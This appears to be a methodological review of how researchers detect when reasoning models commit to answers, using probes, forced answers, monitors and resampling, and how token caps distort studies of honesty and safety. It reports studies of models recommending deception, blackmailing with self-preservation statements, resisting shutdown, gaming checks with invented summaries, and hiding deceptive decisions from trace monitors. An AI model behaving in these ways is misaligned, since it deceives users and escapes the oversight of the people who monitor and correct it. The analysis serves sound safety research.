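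The probes learned which tokens in the prefix to weight, and predicted one of four options. On held-out exam questions, the best probe for R1 matched the final answer 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A simpler probe that read a single token matched it 32% of the time, and one trained on random labels matched it 28% of the time, about chance. Boppana and colleagues take the random-label result as a sign that the probe reads out what the model has computed and doesn't solve the questions itself.

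They call reasoning *performative* if the model is already confident of an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal. To measure this, they divided each trace into 20 equal bins and smoothed each method's accuracy with a quadratic curve. In each bin, they took the difference between the slope of the monitor's curve and the slope for the probe or the forced answers, then averaged the differences over bins and questions.

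| Model and questions | Forced answers against monitor | Probe against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, exam questions | 0.505 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, exam questions | 0.334 | 0.435 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.185 | 0.227 |

The score compares how fast the two methods improve, so 0.505 doesn't mean that forced answers were 50 points more accurate than the monitor. Suppose forced answers improve from 80% to 100% over a trace while the monitor improves from 20% to 95%. With the trace length set to 1, the average slopes are 0.20 and 0.75, and the score is the difference, 0.55. If forced answers instead go from 40% to 95% and the monitor from 15% to 70%, both slopes are 0.55 and the score is zero, even though forced answers are 25 points ahead at every cut.

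R1's near-zero scores on GPQA therefore mean that each stretch of text improved the two kinds of prediction by about the same amount, though probes and forced answers were still somewhat ahead of the monitor. GPT-OSS-120B's scores on GPQA are well above zero, so the contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer for R1. The probes used on GPQA had been trained on exam questions, and GPT-OSS's probes averaged only 51% there.

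The other two methods' lead over the monitor on exam questions comes partly from the monitor's instructions, which were to give no prediction unless the text showed a preference. A monitor allowed to guess would have started closer to them. Even so, on recall questions R1's answer was clearly available long before its text revealed it.

### When forced answers and probes disagree

The methods gave different results on the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, which have between 1.5B and 32B parameters. On the exam questions, the probes became more accurate as the traces went on, while the accuracy of the forced answers barely changed. At the smallest size, the probe was much more accurate than forced answering throughout the trace. The gap narrowed somewhat as the models got larger, though in the two largest, forced answers became less accurate late in the trace.

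Boppana and colleagues suggest that the forcing itself is the cause, because it produces text unlike the model's normal output. Small models seem to handle this badly. If so, a flat line of forced answers reflects how the model handles an interruption and is weak evidence of how far its reasoning had got. Without a probe, a researcher would have concluded that the first three-quarters of a small model's trace brought it no closer to its answer.

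The probes had an advantage over the forced answers, however, because they were trained on many traces whose final answers were known. A probe can pick up a hint that the model doesn't yet use. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises the related problem that a probe may respond to an answer the model is about to mention, whether or not the model has chosen it. Recovering a candidate answer with a probe is therefore not enough to show that the model has decided.

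### Commitment defined by the right answer

Parekh and Goyal used forced answers to label training data. If a trace has T steps and the first correct forced answer comes after step c, they count the share of the trace after commitment as

(T − c) ÷ (T − 1).

A ten-step trace that first gives the right answer after step four scores 6 ÷ 9, or 67%. The researchers trained a probe to recognize steps after this commitment point, then used it in reinforcement learning, giving no reward to traces it scored as mostly post-commitment.

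Their definition keeps the steps in which a model corrects itself. In one example, the model first gets 1,200, then notices a missing subtraction and gets 200. The commitment point is the correction. But the definition goes wrong in three other cases.

- **The model drops a right answer.** One of the traces from Liu and Wang concerns the actor who voices Nala in *The Lion King*. The model brings up Moira Kelly, which is right, rejects the idea and ends on Julie Kavner. If a forced answer at that moment returned Moira Kelly, the rule would count everything after it as empty, although that text turned a right answer into a wrong one.
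- **The model settles on a wrong answer.** A trace that never yields the right answer scores zero, even if the model fixed on the same wrong answer at the first token. A trace in which the model searched until the last step also scores zero. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) avoids this by tracking the model's eventual answer, so wrong answers can count as commitments too.
- **The question has no right answer.** The rule can't be applied to an opinion or a choice between two permitted actions.

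The definition also affects one of Parekh and Goyal's results. On LiveCodeBench, the top third of traces by probe score solved about 33% of the problems, and the bottom third solved about 9%. They conclude that models pad their reasoning when they already know the solution. But by their labels, only a trace that reaches the right answer can have steps after commitment, so the labels themselves create some link between a high score and success.

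Training against the probe roughly tests whether the text after the commitment point does anything, since removing useless text should not lower accuracy. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 83.0% and traces became 19% shorter. On LiveCodeBench, the share of flagged traces fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. The highest accuracy reached during training rose from 30% to 37%, but the final model solved 18.3% of the 131 test problems (about 24), compared with 21.4% (about 28) for a model trained without the probe. With one training run per condition, a gap of four problems could easily be chance.

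### Testing whether the rest of the trace does nothing

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that reasoning does nothing after the model commits to an answer. They forced an answer after every sentence and defined the commitment point as the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. They kept only traces on questions that the model got wrong without reasoning, which removes most lucky early guesses. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH500, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so answers seem to arrive in one jump. The jump came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark.

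They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME problems. In one condition, they kept the full trace and altered only numbers after the commitment point. In the other, they cut the trace at the commitment point and altered numbers before it. The table shows how often the forced answer stayed the same.

| Numbers altered | After the commitment point | Before it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
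| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The text before the commitment point clearly matters more, but altering half the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers, so the answers depended partly on that text too. The experiment couldn't show whether later text works as a check, because Scalena and colleagues asked for an answer immediately after altering the earlier numbers, which gave the model no chance to catch the error. Letting the model continue from the altered prefix would test whether it catches the error. The researchers also warn that the request for an answer pushes the model to commit when it might have kept reasoning, and that later text may have other uses, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

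Every analysis that locates the commitment point from finished traces also uses the final answer to decide where the reasoning could have stopped, and that answer isn't available during the run. In the example with 100 traces, if the checks corrected all five overturned answers, stopping every trace before the checks would lower accuracy by five points, even though the checks changed nothing in the other 95. A fair test has to stop the model with a rule that doesn't use the final answer.

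Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer. This saved 68% of the tokens on the exam questions and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. On GPQA it saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. They note that a model trained only to be right may have good reason to keep going while it is confident, and that by "performative" they don't mean deceptive.

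### Forecasts before any reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested the earliest possible cut by forcing an answer from an empty reasoning trace. Its model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answers questions about future events, usually with news articles in the prompt. The forced answer matched the most common answer from ten ordinary runs on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two other question sets. The model's stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning.

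The 67% has to be compared with a baseline, because ordinary runs also disagree with each other. For a smaller model in the same family, an average of 66% of runs gave the most common answer at the least random setting, and 30% did at the most random. If the 32B model varies as much, a forced answer may agree with the usual one about as often as another full run would.

Reasoning changed the answer on about a third of the questions but raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. Among questions where the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected 4% after full reasoning and repeated the wrong answer on 72%. On two-thirds of questions, reasoning made the leading candidate answer more probable.

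The researchers also trained a classifier to decide, from the forced answer's probabilities alone, whether to answer immediately or to reason. It saved 30% to 47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that reasoning adds little on the questions the classifier chooses to answer immediately, since it chooses before any reasoning is generated.

### Right answers that the prefix does not support

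Even a correct forced answer may not follow from the text before it. Liu and Wang trained a classifier to stop the 32B model when its answer seemed stable, and then read the shortened GPQA traces for questions that the model had originally got right. Their percentages correspond to 33 traces:

| What the reader found | Share | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reached, then unnecessary reasoning | 63.6% | 21 |
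| Stopped just after a supported answer | 18.2% | 6 |
| Stopped too soon, wrong answer | about 15% | 5 |
| Right answer without support in the trace | 3% | 1 |

Liu and Wang conclude that unsupported answers are rare, but the relevant comparison is with the six traces that stopped before the reasoning had reached an answer. One of the six forced answers was right, which is roughly what guessing among four options would give. That answer matched the trace's final answer, so counting matches would have recorded an early decision when the model may have just guessed correctly.

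### What agreement among methods adds

When forced answers and a probe agree, the result is less likely to come from a fault in either one, because a strange prompt can distort only the forced answer, and learning too much from the training data can distort only the probe. For R1 on recall questions, their agreement is strong evidence that the model could have answered early. If the monitor also names the same option, the text has revealed it too.

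Agreement between the probe and the forced answer is much weaker evidence that the model had decided, because both methods can pick up a provisional answer. In one trace, R1 was asked what a line of Python code prints, and the probe reached 90% confidence in option B. At step 38 the model considered how the newer version of Python behaves, and both its text and the probe switched to option C. A forced answer just before that step would probably also have been B, so the two methods would have agreed on an answer the model was about to abandon.

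Changing the model's internal state gives another kind of evidence. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe that could predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The reasoning that followed often justified the new choice.

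This shows that the early signal can influence the outcome, which a matching forced answer can't show, but it doesn't settle whether the model had decided. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reversed answers in a similar way and notes that the push may partly act on the choice of the final answer token, without changing any earlier belief.

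## Capped reasoning in studies of honesty and safety

When a question has a right answer, researchers can check it against the answer a model is forced to give when its reasoning is cut off. They can then tell whether the cut lost a correct answer that the full trace would have reached. They have no such check for a choice of conduct, such as whether to admit a mistake. If a model picks the honest option under a 500-token cap and the deceptive one without a cap, researchers can't use either choice to correct the other.

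The full trace is also a weaker reference for dilemmas than for arithmetic. A model that can do a sum will usually get the same result on every attempt, but its choice in a dilemma may change from run to run. One uncapped run therefore doesn't show what the model would normally do, and researchers have to compare behaviour rates over many runs. The request for an answer may also matter more, because the pressure to decide is part of the situation the model is responding to.

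### Dilemmas with a price on honesty

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, from a new set called DoubleBind, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis. The person can accept the praise, or correct the manager and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers also took dilemmas about honesty from an existing set, DailyDilemmas, and added losses for telling the truth.

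The model has to recommend one of two lettered options, which people have labelled as honest or deceptive. The study therefore measures how often a model recommends deception, not how often it deceives its own user. The deceptive option isn't always selfish. In one dilemma, a babysitter has secretly given meat to the child of strict vegetarians, and the parents ask who ate it. Gemma 3 27B recommended that the babysitter claim to have eaten it, mainly to protect the child.

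The main tests used models trained to follow instructions but not specifically to write reasoning traces. These were Google's Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B), Qwen3 (4B and 30B) and Olmo 3 7B. Yuan and colleagues also tested versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 trained for reasoning, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash at three thinking levels.

The study measured an immediate forced choice by reading the probabilities of the letters A and B straight after the dilemma. In the reasoning condition, the model was asked to deliberate first and then to decide, and the study read the same probabilities. The prompt set the deliberation at exactly 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or left the length open.

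When models had to choose immediately, the honest option was the more likely one in about 80% of cases, and its probability tended to fall as the cost of honesty rose. Reasoning made the honest option more likely across the model families, and longer reasoning generally raised its probability further. Gemini 3 Flash became more honest with reasoning, but changing its thinking level made almost no difference.

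Yuan and colleagues chart the size of the increase separately for each model, dataset and sentence count, and give no overall figure. If the honest option already leads in about 80% of cases, reasoning can turn at most the other 20% from deception to honesty. Their main chart shows the share of dilemmas in which the probability of honesty rose. That share can be large even if few choices change, because a rise from 0.90 to 0.92 counts the same as a rise from 0.10 to 0.90. The chart marks the changed choices separately.

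They contrast the result with experiments on people, who tend to be more honest under time pressure. The comparison is loose because a person with a deadline knows about it and can finish a quick decision. That is closer to telling a model to reason for one sentence than to forcing it to choose without warning.

### A short deliberation and an interrupted long one

Yuan and colleagues vary reasoning in two ways. They instruct the model to write four sentences, and a model that complies reasons less. In a separate analysis, they interrupt the reasoning by forcing a choice at every sentence boundary, using traces whose length they don't state.

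A short trace and a truncated long one could give different results because Gemma's traces usually give the advantages and drawbacks of one option, then those of the other, then a decision. A four-sentence trace has to cover all of this. The first four sentences of a long trace may only describe how difficult the dilemma is, and a cut in the middle may leave the model with a full assessment of one option and nothing about the other.

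Yuan and colleagues base their claim that longer reasoning brings more honesty on the instructed lengths, so interruption can't explain it. They use the boundary choices to measure how stable the answers are. They don't compare the honesty rates from the two methods at matched lengths, although this would take little extra computing. The gap between the rates would estimate the effect of interruption.

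An instruction about length can also change more than the length, and Gemma's traces show signs of this. In some runs the prompt mentioned a budget of 2,048 tokens, and Gemma treated it as a target. One trace contains a promise of "a very thorough analysis", and another contains a remark that the question is getting a lot of space "as requested".

One experiment in the study did cap reasoning, at 512 tokens. In it, the researchers added random noise to the model's internal activity during reasoning to test whether deceptive answers are fragile. Gemma 27B's traces averaged 1,237 words in another of the study's tests, so the cap, about 380 words, probably cut off many traces in the noise experiment. The noise results may therefore reflect interrupted reasoning.

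### What a cut would find in these traces

The boundary choices show how a study of model conduct could go wrong if it used a token cap. Yuan and colleagues define a segment as a run of consecutive sentences with the same forced choice. They looked only at cases where the reasoned answer differed from the immediate one, with equal numbers moving toward honesty and toward deception. Honest segments were longer than deceptive ones.

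Honest and deceptive segments alternate within a trace, so they occur in about equal numbers. If the honest ones are longer on average, the model would choose honestly at more of the sentence boundaries. For example, if honest segments average six sentences and deceptive ones four, a cut at a random sentence would give an honest answer 60% of the time, even though half of these traces end in deception. The cap would make the model look more honest than it is on these dilemmas.

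Deceptive answers first appeared later in the trace than honest ones and took longer to settle, so an early cut stops some traces before they turn deceptive. Segments also tended to be longer later in the trace, with an average correlation between length and position of 0.77 for honest segments and 0.57 for deceptive ones. The answer at a late cut should therefore differ from the final answer less often than the answer at an early cut. In the full set of dilemmas, where more answers move toward honesty than away from it, an early cut could instead overstate deception.

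Even when reasoning is cut at zero, the prompt can change the answer. In some of the cases where reasoning changed the answer, the choice had already flipped at the first boundary, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to deliberate, or the different wording of the request for a decision, was enough to flip it. Yuan and colleagues found that this prompt effect often moved the answer toward honesty.

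A researcher can get a model's choice without any reasoning by asking for it immediately, or by asking the model to reason and cutting it off before the first word. The second method, a cap of zero, is the fair baseline for a 500-token cap because the prompt is the same. Suppose the honesty rate is 80% with the immediate request, 86% with an instruction to reason and an empty trace, and 90% after 16 sentences of reasoning. Comparing the first figure with the last would credit the reasoning with 10 points, but 6 of them came from the prompt.

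Models also favored whichever option the dilemma listed last, and reasoning weakened this bias. (This is separate from the worry that a forced answer follows the last option in an unfinished trace.) Yuan and colleagues randomized the order, but this doesn't fully cancel the effect when most answers are honest. If a model without the bias would choose honestly 80% of the time, listing the honest option last can raise the rate only a little, say to 90%, while listing the deceptive option last might lower it to 60%. The average is 75%, so reasoning that merely removed the bias would raise the rate to 80%.

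The results partly fit a bias toward the last option that fades with reasoning. Reasoning increased honesty more when the deceptive option came last. But it also increased honesty in nearly all conditions with the honest option last, where a fading bias would have lowered it. The bias therefore can't account for the whole effect, though it can inflate the difference between an immediate choice and a reasoned one. Reporting the two orders separately at each cap would show by how much.

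### Do deceptive answers change more easily?

Yuan and colleagues propose that honesty rises because deceptive answers occupy small, unstable regions of the model's internal space. Almost any movement through that space, including from writing more tokens, would then tend to lead the model to an honest answer. As evidence, they report that deceptive answers flipped far more often than honest ones when they reworded the dilemma, sampled new traces or added noise.

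Simple arithmetic produces part of this pattern. Suppose that 80 of 100 first answers are honest and 20 deceptive, and that the researchers draw a second answer to each dilemma in exactly the same way. Because the two draws are interchangeable, the number of changes from honest to deceptive should equal the number in the other direction. If it is 8 each way, the flip rates are

8 ÷ 80 = 10% for honest answers and 8 ÷ 20 = 40% for deceptive ones.

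The deceptive answers look four times as fragile only because there are fewer of them. This weakens the evidence from new samples, and the evidence from rewording if the original wording is just one version among many. It doesn't affect the noise test, because a disturbed run and an undisturbed run aren't interchangeable. It mostly doesn't affect the balanced sample of segments either.

The argument that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain the effect should also be treated with caution. The researchers cut Gemma 27B's reasoning traces just before the decision appeared, then asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the model's recommendation from each trace. Half the traces led to honesty and half to deception. Gemini was right on about 97% of the honest ones and 53% of the deceptive ones.

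Gemini predicted deception in about 3% of the honest cases and 53% of the deceptive ones, so its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time. The paper describes the 53% as no better than chance, but a reader that had learned nothing from the traces would have predicted deception equally often in both groups. About half of the deceptive traces revealed the decision, and the other half read like honest ones. With two other models and a simpler cut at 1,000 words, which sometimes left the decision visible, accuracy on deceptive traces was 73% and 81%.

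Half of the deceptive recommendations came without a visible sign, which is a warning for anyone who monitors traces. The result also matters for capped experiments, because the cut removed about a fifth of the average trace, including the decision and the argument for it. A prefix can therefore look balanced even when the run ends in deception.

### Refusals after a partial trace

Most other work on cut traces and safety measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones that look suspicious. They sampled eight traces per request, cut each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from every prefix. The models answered in free text and weren't forced to choose a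 letter. Four classifier models judged whether each response was a refusal.

If q is the share of refusals among the responses from one prefix, their measure of disagreement is

4q(1 − q),

averaged over prefixes. It is 0 if all eight responses agree and 1 if they split evenly. Eight coin flips would average 0.875. The measured values were below 0.2 even at the 20% cut, and fell further at later cuts. Ri and colleagues conclude that the model mostly completes a course set by the start of the trace, and that later reasoning rarely changes it.

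The measure doesn't quite test that, because it compares responses from the same prefix. If all eight responses comply at the 20% cut and all eight refuse after the full trace, disagreement is zero at both points even though the reasoning reversed the outcome. A direct test would compare q at 20% with q at 100% for the same trace. Low disagreement also doesn't rule out an effect of the cut itself, since an interruption that always pushed the model toward compliance would make the eight responses agree.

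Two of their other results are better evidence of an early decision. A probe of the model's internal state at the first token of the trace predicted whether the finished run would refuse, with a score of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These runs were not interrupted, so interruption can't explain the result, but the probe may partly be detecting how harmful the request looks.

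The researchers also looked for places where the text of the trace swung between refusing and complying. Between 15% and 34% of traces had at least one such swing. They cut the trace before and after each swing and sampled 100 responses at each point. In 71% to 92% of cases, the refusal rate showed no statistically significant change. When it did change, it nearly always moved in the same direction as the text. Comparing two cuts in the same trace works well in conduct studies because a constant effect of interruption shifts both rates equally and cancels out of the difference. It fails only if the interruption pushes the rate so close to 0% or 100% that nothing can move it.

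Ri and colleagues capped every reasoning trace at 16,384 tokens, closed any trace that reached the limit, and allowed 1,024 tokens for the response. At most 0.88% of the unmodified models' runs hit the cap. Even under the worst-case assumption about those runs, the overall refusal rates would change by less than one percentage point.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, asked whether someone could stop an unsafe response before the model finishes reasoning. They used five open-weight models trained on long reasoning traces without further safety training. They gave each model a thinking budget of 500 to 8,000 tokens, split the trace into sentences, and removed the sentences one at a time from the end. After each removal, the model wrote a new response, and an automatic judge labelled it safe or unsafe.

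They then trained a probe on the internal states at the ends of sentences. For a 7B model with 4,000 thinking tokens, the probe could predict with moderate accuracy, from the first 20 sentences, whether a response written up to 50 sentences later would be safe. Its F1 score for finding safe responses (which balances false alarms against misses and runs from 0 to 100) rose steadily from about 50 with only the request to between 75 and 80 with the full trace, so much of the signal came from the request.

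A probe trained only on responses written immediately after a prefix of the reasoning trace predicted later responses better than a probe trained to predict them. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the first part of the trace largely determines how safe the response will be.

They label each cut on the assumption that regenerating the response from the first i sentences "simulates the model's behavior had it only reasoned for i sentences". But if interruption itself makes these models comply more, some of the unsafe labels at early cuts reflect the interruption rather than the shorter reasoning. The probe could still be useful to a company that plans to stop traces in the same way. Predicting what an uninterrupted model will do requires labels from runs that the model finished.

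Chan and colleagues did not constrain the response. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) instead uses budget forcing with the words "Final Answer:" to study how reasoning length affects safety. Those words suit a mathematics problem, but after a request that a model might decline, they imply that an answer will follow, which could change the refusal rate at every budget.

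### Letting the model finish

Researchers can cut a reasoning trace at a chosen point and, instead of forcing an answer, let the model continue from there many times, each time until it stops by itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this method, called *resampling*, on a test in which a model acting as an agent can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. For each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail. They then resampled 100 times from every sentence, and a language model judged each outcome.

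The share of continuations from a given prefix that end in blackmail shows how far that prefix commits the model to it. In the invented run with options A and B, the forced answer at token 500 is A. If 85 of 100 continuations from the same prefix ended in B, the experimenter would know that the model was likely to choose B even though the text so far leaned toward A.

Macar and colleagues used the method to measure how much a sentence matters, by comparing the outcomes when the sentence is kept with the outcomes when the model writes something different in its place. Models often bring a deleted idea back later, so the researchers also counted how many rounds of resampling it took to keep an idea out of the rest of the trace.

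Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four rounds. Their absence changed the outcome by only 0.001 to 0.003, on a scale where 0 means identical. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The researchers conclude that the statements about survival mostly justify a choice that comes from elsewhere. An experimenter who cut the reasoning just after a statement about survival and forced the model to choose could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion.

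They also compared resampled sentences with inserted ones. To see whether doubt or ethical concern would deter blackmail, they inserted sentences they had written themselves or taken from other models or from the same model in other contexts. These changed the blackmail rate very little. When they instead resampled, letting the model generate candidates at that point and keeping one that expressed the same idea, the effects were much larger, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

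In the blackmail test, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones. A model computes its next token from the text alone, with no record of who wrote each sentence, so this difference must come from the wording and how well it fits the surrounding text. An inserted end-of-thinking token is also text that the model was unlikely to write at that point, and reasoning leakage is one way a model keeps reasoning despite it.

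Resampling avoids the interruption, but it can't replace a cap. Suppose a model blackmails in 10% of uncapped runs. If researchers cut fresh traces at token 500, or at any other point, and let the model finish each one, the expected rate is still 10%, because the model generates both parts as it would in an uncapped run. Resampling can show how a particular trace builds toward a behaviour, but not how behaviour changes with the amount of reasoning.

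Resampling each sentence 100 times also takes a lot of compute, since a trace of 100 sentences needs 10,000 completions and 20 such traces need 200,000. To study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job candidate, Macar and colleagues resampled only once per sentence but collected 500 traces for each version of a résumé, then grouped similar sentences. Their method suits questions about kinds of sentence, while resampling each sentence many times suits the study of a single trace.

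Forced answers and resampling can give different results even when the manipulation is similar. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers took the opening 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning behind one decision, attached it to the prompt for another decision that had ended in a different action, and forced the model to choose an action. The model mostly chose the action from the borrowed reasoning, with a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action that belonged to the prompt. It had no opportunity to notice that the reasoning didn't fit the prompt.

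Macar and colleagues took reasoning traces in which a hint had led a 14B model to a wrong answer but the trace never mentioned the hint. They added the openings of these traces to a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the openings got longer, and the increase was usually gradual rather than caused by a single sentence. The bias therefore persisted through further reasoning, which forcing an immediate answer could not have shown.

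### Budgets that the model can ignore

Some studies of misaligned conduct vary the token budget but let the model finish its reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) put a token budget in the prompt, added a phrase such as "think harder", and told the model to use all of its thinking tokens. For the zero-budget condition, they switched reasoning off or gave the model an empty trace. They used 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about AI risk, which the model answered by letter.

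The clearest trend was on 953 questions about whether a model minds being switched off. As reasoning got longer, the share of answers that expressed no wish to survive fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and stayed at about 71% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Gema and colleagues chose to analyse this set because its trend was clear, while most of the others were flat or noisy. A 13-point drop over 953 questions is too large to be a chance result that they happened to select, but it concerns one model and one subject.

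The model ended its own traces, so interruption can't explain the drop, but the instruction might. Claude Sonnet 4's longer answers contained more introspection and more emotional language, as one might expect from a model told to keep thinking about how it feels.

Gema and colleagues have evidence from logic puzzles that the way length is varied can reverse the result. When they requested larger budgets, the three Claude models they tested solved more puzzles. When they sampled five responses per puzzle with no stated budget and ranked them by length, the longer responses were less accurate in all nine models. Ranking responses by their natural length has the selection problem described earlier, in which attempts that go wrong run long.

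*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) also relies on natural variation for one result. It reports that models' errors become less consistent from run to run as their traces get longer, both across questions and when it splits the responses to each question into shorter and longer ones. The same selection problem could explain this.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured how often models score well by doing something unintended. In one of its eight settings, the model has to summarize an empty file and can invent a summary that passes an automatic check. In another, it can meet a sales quota by recording an invalid sale. The study compared low and high reasoning effort, which for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro meant budgets of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens.

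All six models gamed the task more often at high effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where the effect reversed. For the two Claude models, the rate was highest, or tied for highest, with no reasoning. It fell with a little reasoning and rose again with more, so a study that compared only reasoning and no reasoning would have missed the rise.

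These studies measure an action in a task, so extraction is not a concern, but it is less clear how much the budgets changed the amount of thinking. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens per request. The model used a median of 420 tokens per turn with the larger budget and 387 with the smaller one, and total thinking per session was about the same. The researchers treat the two settings as repeated samples of one model. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) similarly reports that effort settings left the average length of reasoning almost unchanged on arithmetic and made a modest difference on longer tasks.

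If a model's behaviour doesn't change with its token budget, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how many reasoning tokens it used. Reasoning may have no effect on the behaviour, or the model may have reasoned for about as long in every condition. Either could explain Gemini 3 Flash's flat result in the honesty study.

### Reasoning switched on and off

Switching reasoning off is a cap at zero that some models have practised in training, so it interrupts nothing. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, compared the two modes of four Qwen3 models on harmful requests, and had GPT-4.1 score the responses for harm. The rate of harmful responses was higher with reasoning in every case:

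| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.1% | 7.4% |

*SafeRBench* (2025) made the same kind of comparison on the same model family and found that reasoning made the 0.6B and 235B models riskier but the mid-sized models safer. The two studies used different requests and scoring, and either difference could explain the conflict. Neither result predicts the effect of a cap between zero and the natural length, because the two modes differ in training as well as in length.

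Ri and colleagues also tested harmless requests, which Yan and colleagues left out. They ran each request 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without, and took the majority outcome for each condition. The outcome was the same in both conditions for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4 complied more with harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B did the reverse, so none of the four models improved on both measures.

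A token cap could change how willing a model is to answer requests in general. If cutting off its reasoning makes a model refuse more often whatever the request, the cap would look like a safety improvement on a test with only harmful requests.
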